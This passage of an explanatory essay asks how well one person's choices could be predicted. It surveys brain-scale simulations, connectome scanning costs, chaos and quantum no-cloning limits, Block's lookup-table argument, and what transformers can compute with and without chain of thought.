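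The result suggests that a point neuron, with one voltage and one threshold, misses much of what a large cortical cell does with its inputs, but it does not show that Bob's decisions depend on those missing details. They might matter little once thousands of cells act together, or they might be essential. The experiment also used a detailed model of a neuron as its target, not a living neuron, so it cannot show whether that model was detailed enough.

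### Simulations the size of a brain

Several teams have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain. The largest so far appears to be the one in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026), which had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen and sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1% of what those nodes could theoretically deliver. Such a low percentage is expected when a program spends much of its time fetching scattered data from memory and sending small messages. Messages in the simulation averaged 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

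The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. If Bob met someone new on Monday, a model like this could not retain a memory of the meeting until Tuesday.

The wiring is also mostly invented. The team used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. A cortical voxel in the model holds almost 900,000 neurons on average. The scans give the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to another voxel, and the program then picks the individual connections, their strengths and their delays at random. Even if the scans came from Bob, two runs with different random numbers would produce two different brains, both consistent with his scans.

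Random wiring also saves memory. The program can redraw a neuron's synapses from the same random seed each time the neuron spikes, so it doesn't have to store them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. An emulation of Bob could not use this method, because no short seed would regenerate his actual synapses.

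An earlier model, the Digital Brain, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tuned it to match recordings of people looking at pictures, made with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Across the cortex, the model's activity correlated with the recordings at 0.75. Lu's team also trained it to predict participants' emotional ratings of the pictures, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.66.

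That result comes closer than the others to predicting what people do. But each voxel was a 3-millimetre cube holding about two million neurons on average. Many patterns of spikes would give the same total activity in a voxel, so matching the totals does not show that the simulated neurons behave like the participant's. A far smaller model might have predicted the ratings just as well.

The Digital Brain was also too slow to forecast anything. It took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, depending on how often its neurons fired, so a one-minute forecast would arrive more than an hour late.

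The most detailed recent simulation covers a much smaller brain region, the cortex of a mouse. In 2025 a team of Japanese and American researchers ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They modeled each neuron as a branching tree of compartments. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as that model.

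One widely reported simulation hasn't been run at full size. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The team made estimates for large machines by having a few processors build only their own shares of a big network and measuring the time and memory this took. Their actual simulations used up to 1,024 GPUs on another machine, enough for about 230 million neurons.

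That network is also generic, with two kinds of neuron connected at random. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said of the JUPITER plans that researchers can make simulations "of the size of a brain" but not of the brain itself (Tangermann, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*).

### Scanning one individual

To replace the random wiring with Bob's, someone would have to map his synapses. A complete map of a nervous system's connections is called a connectome. The established method is electron microscopy. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next.

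This destroys the brain, so it cannot be used to predict a living person. At best, the emulation could show what Bob would have done had he lived. The images also would not show the voltages of his neurons at the moment of death, so Alice would have to guess the emulation's starting activity.

Imaging a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres in cubes 10 nanometres across would produce data for 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes. At two bytes per cube, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so one brain would fill 15% of it.

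Finishing the scan within a year would mean recording about 600 terabits a second. That is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN produce about 8,000 terabits of raw data a second and discard most of it at the detector. Existing methods can compress brain images by a factor of 128 without impairing the later tracing of neurons, which would cut the rate to about 5 terabits a second.

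Scanning speed is a bigger problem. At current speeds, scanning one human brain in ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. The largest piece of human brain imaged so far in enough detail to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

People then have to correct the tracing, because software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two together. A single false join can make unconnected parts of the brain appear connected. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the original release included 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. In the largest mouse sample, also a cubic millimetre, people have fully corrected about 1,700 of about 100,000 neurons.

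At 3.5 hours per neuron, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work. Even at $10 an hour, the price Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading, it would cost $3 trillion. The work could take longer, because a neuron's branches often extend far beyond a one-millimetre sample. It could also take less time, because about 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and most of them are small.

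Automation may quickly cut the cost of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a preprint on an AI system called PATHFINDER, whose developers report that it lets proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. If the same gain applied to a whole human brain, the cost would fall from $3 trillion to about $36 billion. So far, the claim is based on high-quality images from one type of microscope.

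### From wiring to activity

Even with a perfect wiring diagram, Alice could not tell what Bob's brain does. Suppose that ten neurons connect to an eleventh, and that a spike from any one of them raises the eleventh's voltage by one millivolt. Ten spikes arriving together will set off the eleventh neuron if it fires at 8 millivolts above its resting voltage, but not if it fires at 15, even though the connections are the same in both cases.

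Electron microscopy reveals very little about such properties. It does not directly show which ion channels a neuron has or which receptors are at a synapse. It also misses the hormones and other signalling molecules that change how whole groups of neurons respond, some of which come from the rest of the body. If Bob is hungry when he decides whether to sign a contract, the emulation may have to include the effects of hunger on his brain.

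*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, examines how much the missing properties matter. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a real brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. They gave the student the teacher's exact connections and connection strengths, but withheld other properties of the teacher's neurons. In a real brain, a microscope can only estimate connection strengths. Even with exact strengths, the shared wiring often constrained the activity only weakly. A student could match the neurons it was trained on while its other neurons behaved differently from the teacher's.

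They also found that recording from more neurons fixed the problem. Recordings from a small subset were enough to make the rest of the student's activity match the teacher's. Real brains may allow other shortcuts. For example, Holler and colleagues showed that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably indicates its strength.

Recordings from individual human neurons are very scarce. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, surgeons inserted fine probes into the brains of eight patients during operations and recorded 596 neurons, typically for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. Scanners outside the skull cover far more of the brain, but they average over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible. They propose learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, then using that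 relationship to fill gaps in the data from larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that rules learned from a fish or a fly would apply to a human.

The main successes so far have been with small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and models that combine its nervous system with a simulated body reproduce some of its basic behaviours. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues modelled the fruit fly brain with more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses, taken from the connectome of one adult. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets from its predicted neurotransmitter. They fitted only one parameter, the overall strength of a synapse, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends its feeding tube respond at about 80% of its maximum rate.

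The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming, even though its neurons were silent without input and it left out most of the chemical signalling that adjusts neurons' behaviour.

This result appears to conflict with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's because the two studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mainly asked whether activating or silencing certain neurons would affect others in a known circuit. Knowing which neurons connect and whether they excite or inhibit each other may be enough to answer such questions. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tried to predict the detailed activity over time of networks whose neurons feed back on one another, where an error in one neuron's properties can affect all the others.

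Predicting a person could resemble either case. The wiring might be enough to predict a reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a hot pan, but a decision Bob spends a week considering probably depends on much more.

Researchers at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, have modelled parts of the mouse brain, including a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. In May 2026 the institute reported that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish might be three to eight years away. It said a human emulation was probably a few decades away and would need something like an entire data centre.

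Those forecasts are about emulating a brain of each species, which is easier than predicting one individual. Shiu's team built a model from one fly's wiring and tested it against experiments on other flies. The model worked because flies have similar feeding circuits. Likewise, Vishwanathan and colleagues used the wiring of one zebrafish to model how the brain holds the eyes steady, and the model matched the pattern of activity in 20 other fish.

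Individual differences may matter more for the activity of a whole brain. One team trained a model to predict the activity of a particular zebrafish's brain from about an hour and a half of recordings, and training it on two other fish first did not improve the predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against reading much into a single early attempt. But a model of what all human brains have in common will only partly help Alice predict whether Bob will sign, because some people in his position would sign and others would refuse.

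## How far do chaos and quantum physics limit prediction of one person?

Suppose Alice has a correct model of Bob's brain, down to individual neurons, and a computer fast enough to run it ahead of him. She still has to measure the current state of his brain to start the model, and her measurements will contain small errors. How much these errors matter depends on whether the brain's activity shrinks or magnifies them.

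### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if two copies that start in almost the same state soon behave quite differently. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they separate. If the gap between the copies starts at ε₀, then after t seconds, for as long as it stays small, it is on average about

ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(λt)

The gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. A network has many exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can be slightly off. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) describes each exponent as the average rate at which an error in its direction grows or shrinks. Almost any error has some component in the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent matters most.

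Alice's forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size she can tolerate, ε_max. Setting ε₀ × e^(λT) equal to ε_max and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(ε_max / ε₀)

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the horizon very slowly. Suppose λ is 10 per second, and Alice measures voltages to within a microvolt and can tolerate errors of up to a millivolt. The ratio is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is 6.9, so her forecast lasts 0.69 seconds. With instruments a thousand times more precise, she would gain only another 0.69 seconds. To forecast a full minute, she would need a starting error about 10²⁶⁰ times smaller than the error she can tolerate. If λ were 1 per second, the factor would be about 10²⁶, which is still far beyond any voltmeter.

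### One extra spike

Experiments on rats provide evidence that a real brain magnifies small errors. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) examined what happens when a neuron fires one extra spike. They injected tiny pulses of current into 40 neurons in anaesthetised rats, in the area of cortex that handles touch signals from the whiskers, and measured how much each pulse raised the chance of a spike. They then used published measurements to work out how large a pulse one natural input delivers.

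An extra input gave the receiving neuron about a 1.9% chance of an extra spike. Each neuron connects to roughly 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes about 28 more, give or take 13. If each of those caused another 28, five rounds would produce some 17 million extra spikes, but the growth levels off because extra spikes from inhibitory neurons cancel extra spikes from excitatory ones. The original pattern of spikes is lost by the time this happens.

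The team checked this by triggering single spikes in ten neurons, thousands of times in all, while recording from the surrounding cells. In the first 10 to 20 milliseconds after each spike, the firing rate of neighbouring neurons rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, compared with a predicted rise of 0.04 to 0.08.

If each round takes about 20 milliseconds, 28-fold growth corresponds to a rate of nearly 170 per second. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in precision would let Alice predict only 0.04 seconds further ahead. This estimate is crude because it counts altered spikes instead of following a tiny error, and these experiments did not measure a Lyapunov exponent.

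London and colleagues cite several earlier computer models that suggested the same thing. One, described in Izhikevich and Edelman's *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008), is a detailed simulation of the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

Whether a simulated network is chaotic depends heavily on how the model represents a neuron. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) simulated networks of up to about 10,000 "theta neurons", which include the runaway rise in voltage that begins a real spike. These networks were chaotic, with a positive largest Lyapunov exponent. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) reports negative exponents for networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which leave out that rise, at every firing rate and connection strength simulated. Their spikes looked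 irregular, but small enough errors died away.

Feng and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in their simulation of 86 billion neurons. That doesn't prove the simulation is stable, since it differs from the smaller networks in other ways. But a model of Bob with the right number of neurons could have the wrong sensitivity to errors, which might make its forecasts look more dependable than they are.

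Monteforte and Wolf also calculated that their chaotic networks lose information about their starting state at a rate on the order of one bit per spike for each neuron, so the total loss grows in proportion to the size of the network. If the same held for Bob's 86 billion neurons, each firing once a second, Alice would need about 86 billion more bits about his starting state for every extra second of an exact forecast. A one-minute forecast would need about 60 extra bits per neuron, enough to specify a voltage to one part in 10¹⁸.

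Even a perfect measurement would not help her for long, because random events in neurons keep adding new errors. A synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) cite an estimate that, for one kind of connection in the cortex, release happens only about 10% of the time in a living brain. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, they simulated a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and included this randomness. They saved the simulation's state and restarted it from there twice, with different random numbers.

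Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as voltages in unrelated runs do. After about 400 milliseconds, the researchers could find no sign that the runs had started from the same state. When they switched off the randomness and added one spike to one neuron, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. If Bob's cortex behaves like this model, nobody can forecast its individual spikes half a second ahead.

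### What averaging and habit protect

None of these studies looked at choices, and Bob does not need identical spikes to make the same choice twice. London and colleagues concluded that because single spikes are so disruptive, the cortex probably does not rely on their exact timing. They think it mainly uses a rate code, in which the average firing rate of many neurons carries the information.

The average activity of many neurons is much steadier than the activity of one. If the noise in 10,000 neurons is independent, the noise in their average is one hundredth as large as in each neuron. But if the noise has a correlation of just 0.01 between each pair, the noise in the average is one tenth as large as in each neuron, and adding more neurons hardly reduces it further.

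Evidence is mixed on whether averaging across neurons removes chaos. *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits* notes that many recordings show only very weak correlations between cortical neurons, which supports the idea that it does. But scalp recordings, which pick up the combined activity of large populations of neurons, also suggest chaos. If that chaos is real, whole regions probably share it, and averaging within a region would not remove it.

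Input from the senses can also override the noise. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, weak signals from the thalamus made neurons fire reliably to within a millisecond, even though the network was chaotic without them. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) reports that cells in simpler networks alternated between precise and unreliable firing while the network as a whole remained strongly chaotic.

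Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found something comparable in awake mice using their whiskers. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, they report that more than 70% of recorded spikes came within brief periods just after a touch, and that the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. London and colleagues had expected that sudden stimuli could produce precise timing, and they applied their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and "higher-order computations". Deciding whether to sign a contract probably has more in common with those than with feeling a touch on a whisker.

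Noise matters more to a decision when the decision is close. Suppose Bob signs if his reasons for signing outweigh his reasons against, and noise in his brain shifts the balance by a random amount. If the reasons for signing are ahead by three standard deviations of the noise, he refuses about once in 740 times. If they are ahead by half a standard deviation, he refuses 31% of the time. A forecaster with only a rough idea of Bob's preferences will do well in the first case, but even one who knew them perfectly would be wrong nearly a third of the time in the second.

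Chaos does much less harm to forecasts of probabilities than to forecasts of particular choices. Noise may determine on which mornings the woman who usually drinks tea has coffee instead, but a forecast that gives tea an 80% chance is still correct. Similarly, meteorologists give useful odds of rain even when they cannot say whether it will rain on a given day.

Chaos most affects predictions of the exact course of a life. Suppose that once a week Bob faces a choice between two options so close that noise settles it, and that each outcome changes whom he meets or what he does next. After 20 weeks there are over a million possible histories. Most of his habits might be the same in all of them, but Alice could not tell in advance which one he would live through.

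### Predicting what Bob will see and hear

Bob is also an open system, meaning that energy and information keep reaching him from outside. Even a perfect emulation of him needs those inputs, so Alice has to predict the people who might phone him, for example, and their plans depend on other people.

Suppose Bob will certainly sign if nobody calls and certainly refuse if his sister calls, and there is a 30% chance that she will. Alice could know everything about Bob and still have only a 70% chance of correctly predicting what he does. Ten such events in a day have 1,024 possible combinations. Alice could run her model on all of them, but she would still need to know how likely each combination was to work out the probability of each result.

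The region she has to consider grows with the length of the forecast. Light can travel halfway around the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, so a message from almost anywhere on Earth could reach Bob within a second, though few of the things that could affect him will. Knowing that he is alone in a quiet room may be enough to forecast his next minute. A forecast for next month has to cover his employer, his family, the news and the viruses going around his office.

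Neuroscientists face a small version of this problem. Nolte and colleagues used simulation partly because nobody can currently measure all the inputs that a local group of neurons receives from the rest of a living brain. Someone who emulates only part of Bob's brain has to supply the signals from the other parts and from the outside world.

Surroundings can also make people easier to predict. Drivers with different brains and moods stop at the same red light. If Alice knows that Bob's train leaves at 8:10 and that he has to be at work by nine, she can predict where he will be at 8:15 without knowing anything about his neurons. She can also keep watching him and update her forecast, as weather services do with new observations. This helps her predict his next choice, but it doesn't help with a prediction that she has to make a year ahead and can't revise.

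### Quantum states that nobody can copy

None of this would stop a predictor with unlimited technology, because in classical physics Alice could in principle measure Bob and everything around him as precisely as she liked. Setting aside limits on computing power, Aaronson asks whether quantum physics allows any device to learn enough about a person, without destroying them, to give accurate probabilities for what they will do.

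Aaronson is interested in Knightian uncertainty as an obstacle to prediction. This kind of uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, has no agreed way to assign a probability. Ordinary quantum randomness, as in radioactive decay, doesn't qualify because physicists can calculate the odds. Almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but people have no similar way to agree on the chance that humans will make contact with aliens in the next 500 years.

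The proposal starts from the no-cloning theorem, according to which no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The simplest case is a qubit, a quantum system that gives either 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Its state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine the odds of each result. Suppose a machine could copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the same machine would turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

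α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two separate copies of the qubit would be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These match only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails on every other state. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because the measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information about α and β.

Alice can get around the theorem if she knows how the state came about. If a photon came from a laser, for example, she can examine the laser and calculate the odds for the photon. Aaronson therefore supposes that some qubits have states that date back to the beginning of the universe and never depended on a large object that someone could have examined. He calls these qubits "freebits". Nobody could copy a freebit or trace it to a source with known odds, so its state would be subject to Knightian uncertainty.

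The last step is amplification. A photon carrying a freebit strikes Bob's brain and slightly moves a few molecules near a sodium channel. The channel opens, its neuron fires, and chaos spreads the effect to other neurons until he makes a different choice. Alice could not have given correct odds for that choice even with unlimited technology, because the odds depended on a state she could not learn.

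### What the proposal needs

These steps depend on freebits existing and reaching people's brains, which nobody has established. Aaronson considers the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, as a possible carrier, but sees two problems with it. Hot gas emitted its photons about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so Alice might be able to calculate their odds from that gas. Also, a person deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would seem to become predictable until they came back up.

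Amplification also has to happen quickly enough to affect a decision. Aaronson says it is unknown whether a microscopic change would take seconds, hours or days to alter large-scale brain activity. The rat experiments cover only the later part of this process because they start with a complete extra spike. Aaronson also quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who says nobody knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum fluctuations and how much from the thermal motion of molecules. The photon must also have no other large-scale effects, or Alice could learn about it from those without touching Bob's brain.

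Even if a freebit changes what Bob's neurons do, it may not change the odds of what he does. Aaronson makes this point about the weather. Suppose a computer uses the best possible measurements of the atmosphere to predict a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on some date next year. One more butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories. Aaronson thinks brains may be different, because a neuron close to its threshold could tip the whole brain into another pattern.

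The work on noisy synapses gives some reason to doubt this. If billions of synapses already release neurotransmitter at random, this constantly pushes many neurons over their firing thresholds, and one more push might barely change the odds of a particular decision. A freebit would need an unusually direct route to the decision to have a noticeable effect amid that noise.

Aaronson remains sceptical of the proposal and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. The objection he takes most seriously concerns an AI that talks like a person and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between equally good answers. If the gerbil's movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, so are the AI's answers, but it seems absurd that disconnecting the gerbil would deprive the AI of its freedom. He replies that another source of noise could replace the gerbil without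 altering the AI's program, whereas a brain may not separate so neatly into a program and a source of noise. He concedes that a brain might separate this way. The smallest details that matter to thought could be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem applies, in which case a scanner could copy everything relevant.

That concession matters more because of decoherence, the process by which a quantum system loses its superpositions as it interacts with its surroundings. Complicated entangled states generally last a few seconds at most, even in laboratory systems cooled to near absolute zero, so they should break down much faster in a warm, wet brain. Aaronson accepts this argument and concludes that the brain's computation and information storage are classical at the scales neuroscientists mostly study. The no-cloning theorem doesn't apply to classical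 information, so if Bob's memories and habits are stored in the strengths of his synapses, quantum physics doesn't prevent Alice from copying them, however hard the scanning may be.

Decoherence rules out a long-lived quantum store of Bob's character that no scanner could read. It does not refute the whole proposal, because a freebit has to survive only until it has affected something larger, such as an ion channel. Alice would still have a record of Bob's character, but she would be missing the microscopic events that sometimes influence him.

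The no-cloning theorem forbids perfect copies of unknown quantum states, but most predictions about a person, such as that Bob will take his usual train, don't require one. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts what people order for dinner, which films they choose and which socks they put on, but regularly gets their most important decisions wrong. He thinks most people would still feel free if such a machine existed. It would be very valuable to a restaurant or a shop, but it might be wrong about the decisions a negotiator most needs to predict.

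Knightian uncertainty can also be too small to notice. Suppose freebits meant the woman's chance of drinking tea could be anything from 79% to 81%. Someone would have to record her breakfasts for about 17 years to tell 80% from 81% with reasonable confidence. If the range ran from 20% to 80%, a forecast of her breakfast would be nearly useless. The no-cloning theorem is compatible with either range. Which one is closer to the truth depends on how strongly brains amplify microscopic events.

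## What can a trained model represent about a person?

To predict what Bob will do next without copying his brain, Alice could train a model on his letters, purchases and past decisions. Training adjusts the model's many values, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data.

A model trained on Bob's records can predict what he will do only if three conditions hold. First, some setting of the model's parameters must make it behave like Bob. Second, training must find that setting or one about as good. Third, Bob's records must be enough to single out that setting, because many settings could fit every letter he has written and still give different predictions about whether he will sign a contract tomorrow. The first condition depends on the model's representational capacity, which is the range of behaviours that a model of its size and design could produce.

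### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that even a very simple neural network can imitate a huge range of functions. The network has a single layer of N units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the inputs x by its own weights w, adds a constant b and passes the result through a fixed S-shaped curve σ. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

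By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any error above zero, some network of this form stays within that error of the function throughout the region. Suppose Alice describes Bob's situation with a fixed list of numbers, and the probability that he signs varies continuously with them. Then some network gives almost exactly the right probability for every situation in such a region.

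The theorem puts no limit on N, however, and N could be extremely large. Suppose a yes-or-no choice depends on 100 yes-or-no facts. These facts have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a rule could assign "yes" or "no" to each one independently, so there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible rules. A model with B bits of parameters has at most 2^B settings, so it needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ bits to cover every rule. That is ten million times the estimate for all the world's digital storage in 2025, and almost every individual rule needs nearly that much.

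Bob almost certainly doesn't follow one of them. Nearly all of them are patternless, whereas the rule Bob follows fits inside his head. If an emulation at the level of neurons and synapses is good enough, a few petabytes can hold it. Alice can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular network of practical size is large enough, because that depends on how patterned Bob's behavior is.

### A table of every conversation

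A model could also store every answer separately, without using any pattern. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a typed conversation this way. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. Block suggests that the programmers might give the answers his Aunt Bertha would give, working them out from a psychological or physiological theory of her. They would therefore need to be able to predict her before they could store her answers.

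Block wanted to show that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent, so the machine only had to be logically possible. He also estimated its size. He started with the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposed ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations.

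A table for Aunt Bertha alone could be smaller, because it needs only one reply to each possible sequence of sentences from the judge. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ possible full-length sequences. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. A reply chosen from 10¹⁵ sentences takes about 50 bits to store, so a table for eight exchanges would use half of that limit. At this pace, the conversation would reach the eighth exchange in less than ten minutes. Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) also rejects the idea that a machine could pass as human purely by memorising answers.

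Block suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the vocabulary to 850 words, or combining a few stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program took 200 lines of code, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But passing for a person is much easier than answering as Aunt Bertha would, and Block concedes that such tricks only delay the table's rapid growth in size.

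Aaronson considers a table that stores a reply to every possible conversation so far, and generously allows two people to exchange 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. The number of entries would have more than 30 billion billion digits, but the table would be finite, so the function it stores is computable. Anyone who thinks that no program could converse like a human being therefore has to argue about resources, for example by conjecturing that every such program needs time, memory or length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

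Each extra exchange multiplies the size of Aunt Bertha's table by 10¹⁵, whereas a program that updates a model of her step by step needs only a little more running time for each one. Block describes such programs, which would calculate the movements of a person's particles, the states of their neurons or their psychology. He notes that a machine able to do this for an hour might continue for a decade with the same apparatus, since it would keep solving the same equations.

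Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for the exponential conjecture, though nobody can disprove it. People hold conversations using brains with about 10¹⁴ synapses, which is a reason to doubt the conjecture. He also mentions a weaker possibility, suggested by Gil Kalai, that an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. In that case, suitable parameters would exist, but training would never reach them.

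### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position i scores the relevance of each position j that it can see. It turns the scores s into weights

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

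and adds to its own list a weighted average of information from those positions. A small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

In a single pass, meaning one run through its layers, a transformer can process all positions in the text at the same time, which makes it quick to train. But a text of 100,000 tokens goes through as many layers as a text of 100, so the number of sequential steps the model can take in a pass doesn't grow with the length of the text.

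*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem about circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The paper proves that if a transformer's numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, it can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. That precision is just enough to point to any position in the text, which takes 20 bits for a million tokens.

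Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit that does the same thing. Averaging n numbers requires majority gates, but each layer still becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a stack of a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers with far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

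TC⁰ still includes many problems, such as multiplication and sorting. Theorists believe that it excludes many problems in P, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, but they haven't proved that TC⁰ and P differ. The results also concern exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input is short, and Block's hour of conversation is only 2,000 words long.

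### Which behaviour could need more

Suppose Bob watches someone hide a ball under one of five cups and swap the cups many times, and Alice wants to predict which cup he will point to. If he follows the swaps correctly, she has to work out where the ball ends up. This is "state tracking", which means following something as it changes, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists the shell game among its hardest cases, along with chess games recorded in certain notations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve these cases in one pass for sequences of unlimited length, unless the complexity class TC⁰ is larger than theorists think. *Olmo Hybrid* notes that such problems may also appear in ordinary text, for instance when the next token is the output of a computer program.

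Alice can avoid going through the swaps one by one, though, by repeatedly combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, as parallel adders do with numbers. She then needs only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can track states like this if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Each doubling of the number of swaps then requires only a fixed number of extra layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) adds that researchers have often found shortcuts of this sort in models of limited depth trained on sequences of a fixed length.

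Real people also lose track of the ball. After 200 swaps Bob may be guessing, and then Alice needs to know which cup he prefers when he guesses. That could be much simpler than following the ball.

A single pass through a model is most likely to fall short when the behaviour to be predicted results from long, careful work in which each step depends on the one before it and there is no known way to combine steps. If Bob spends an evening with a calculator working through the payments in a contract, and signs only if the final figure is positive, a predictor may have to do the same sums. Predicting his habits, tastes and manner of speaking probably doesn't require such a long calculation.

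A transformer can also take more steps by writing them down, which is called chain of thought. It produces a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass over the result. Most modern language models use this method. In the cup example, the model can write the new arrangement after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap.

How much this helps depends on the number of written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a slightly idealised transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, writing them adds very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the state of any machine with a finite number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the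 model can solve exactly the problems in P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows similarly that T written steps are enough to evaluate a circuit of T gates.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the ordinary softmax weights above can simulate any Turing machine if they can write an unlimited number of steps. These results concern what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may not find that setting.

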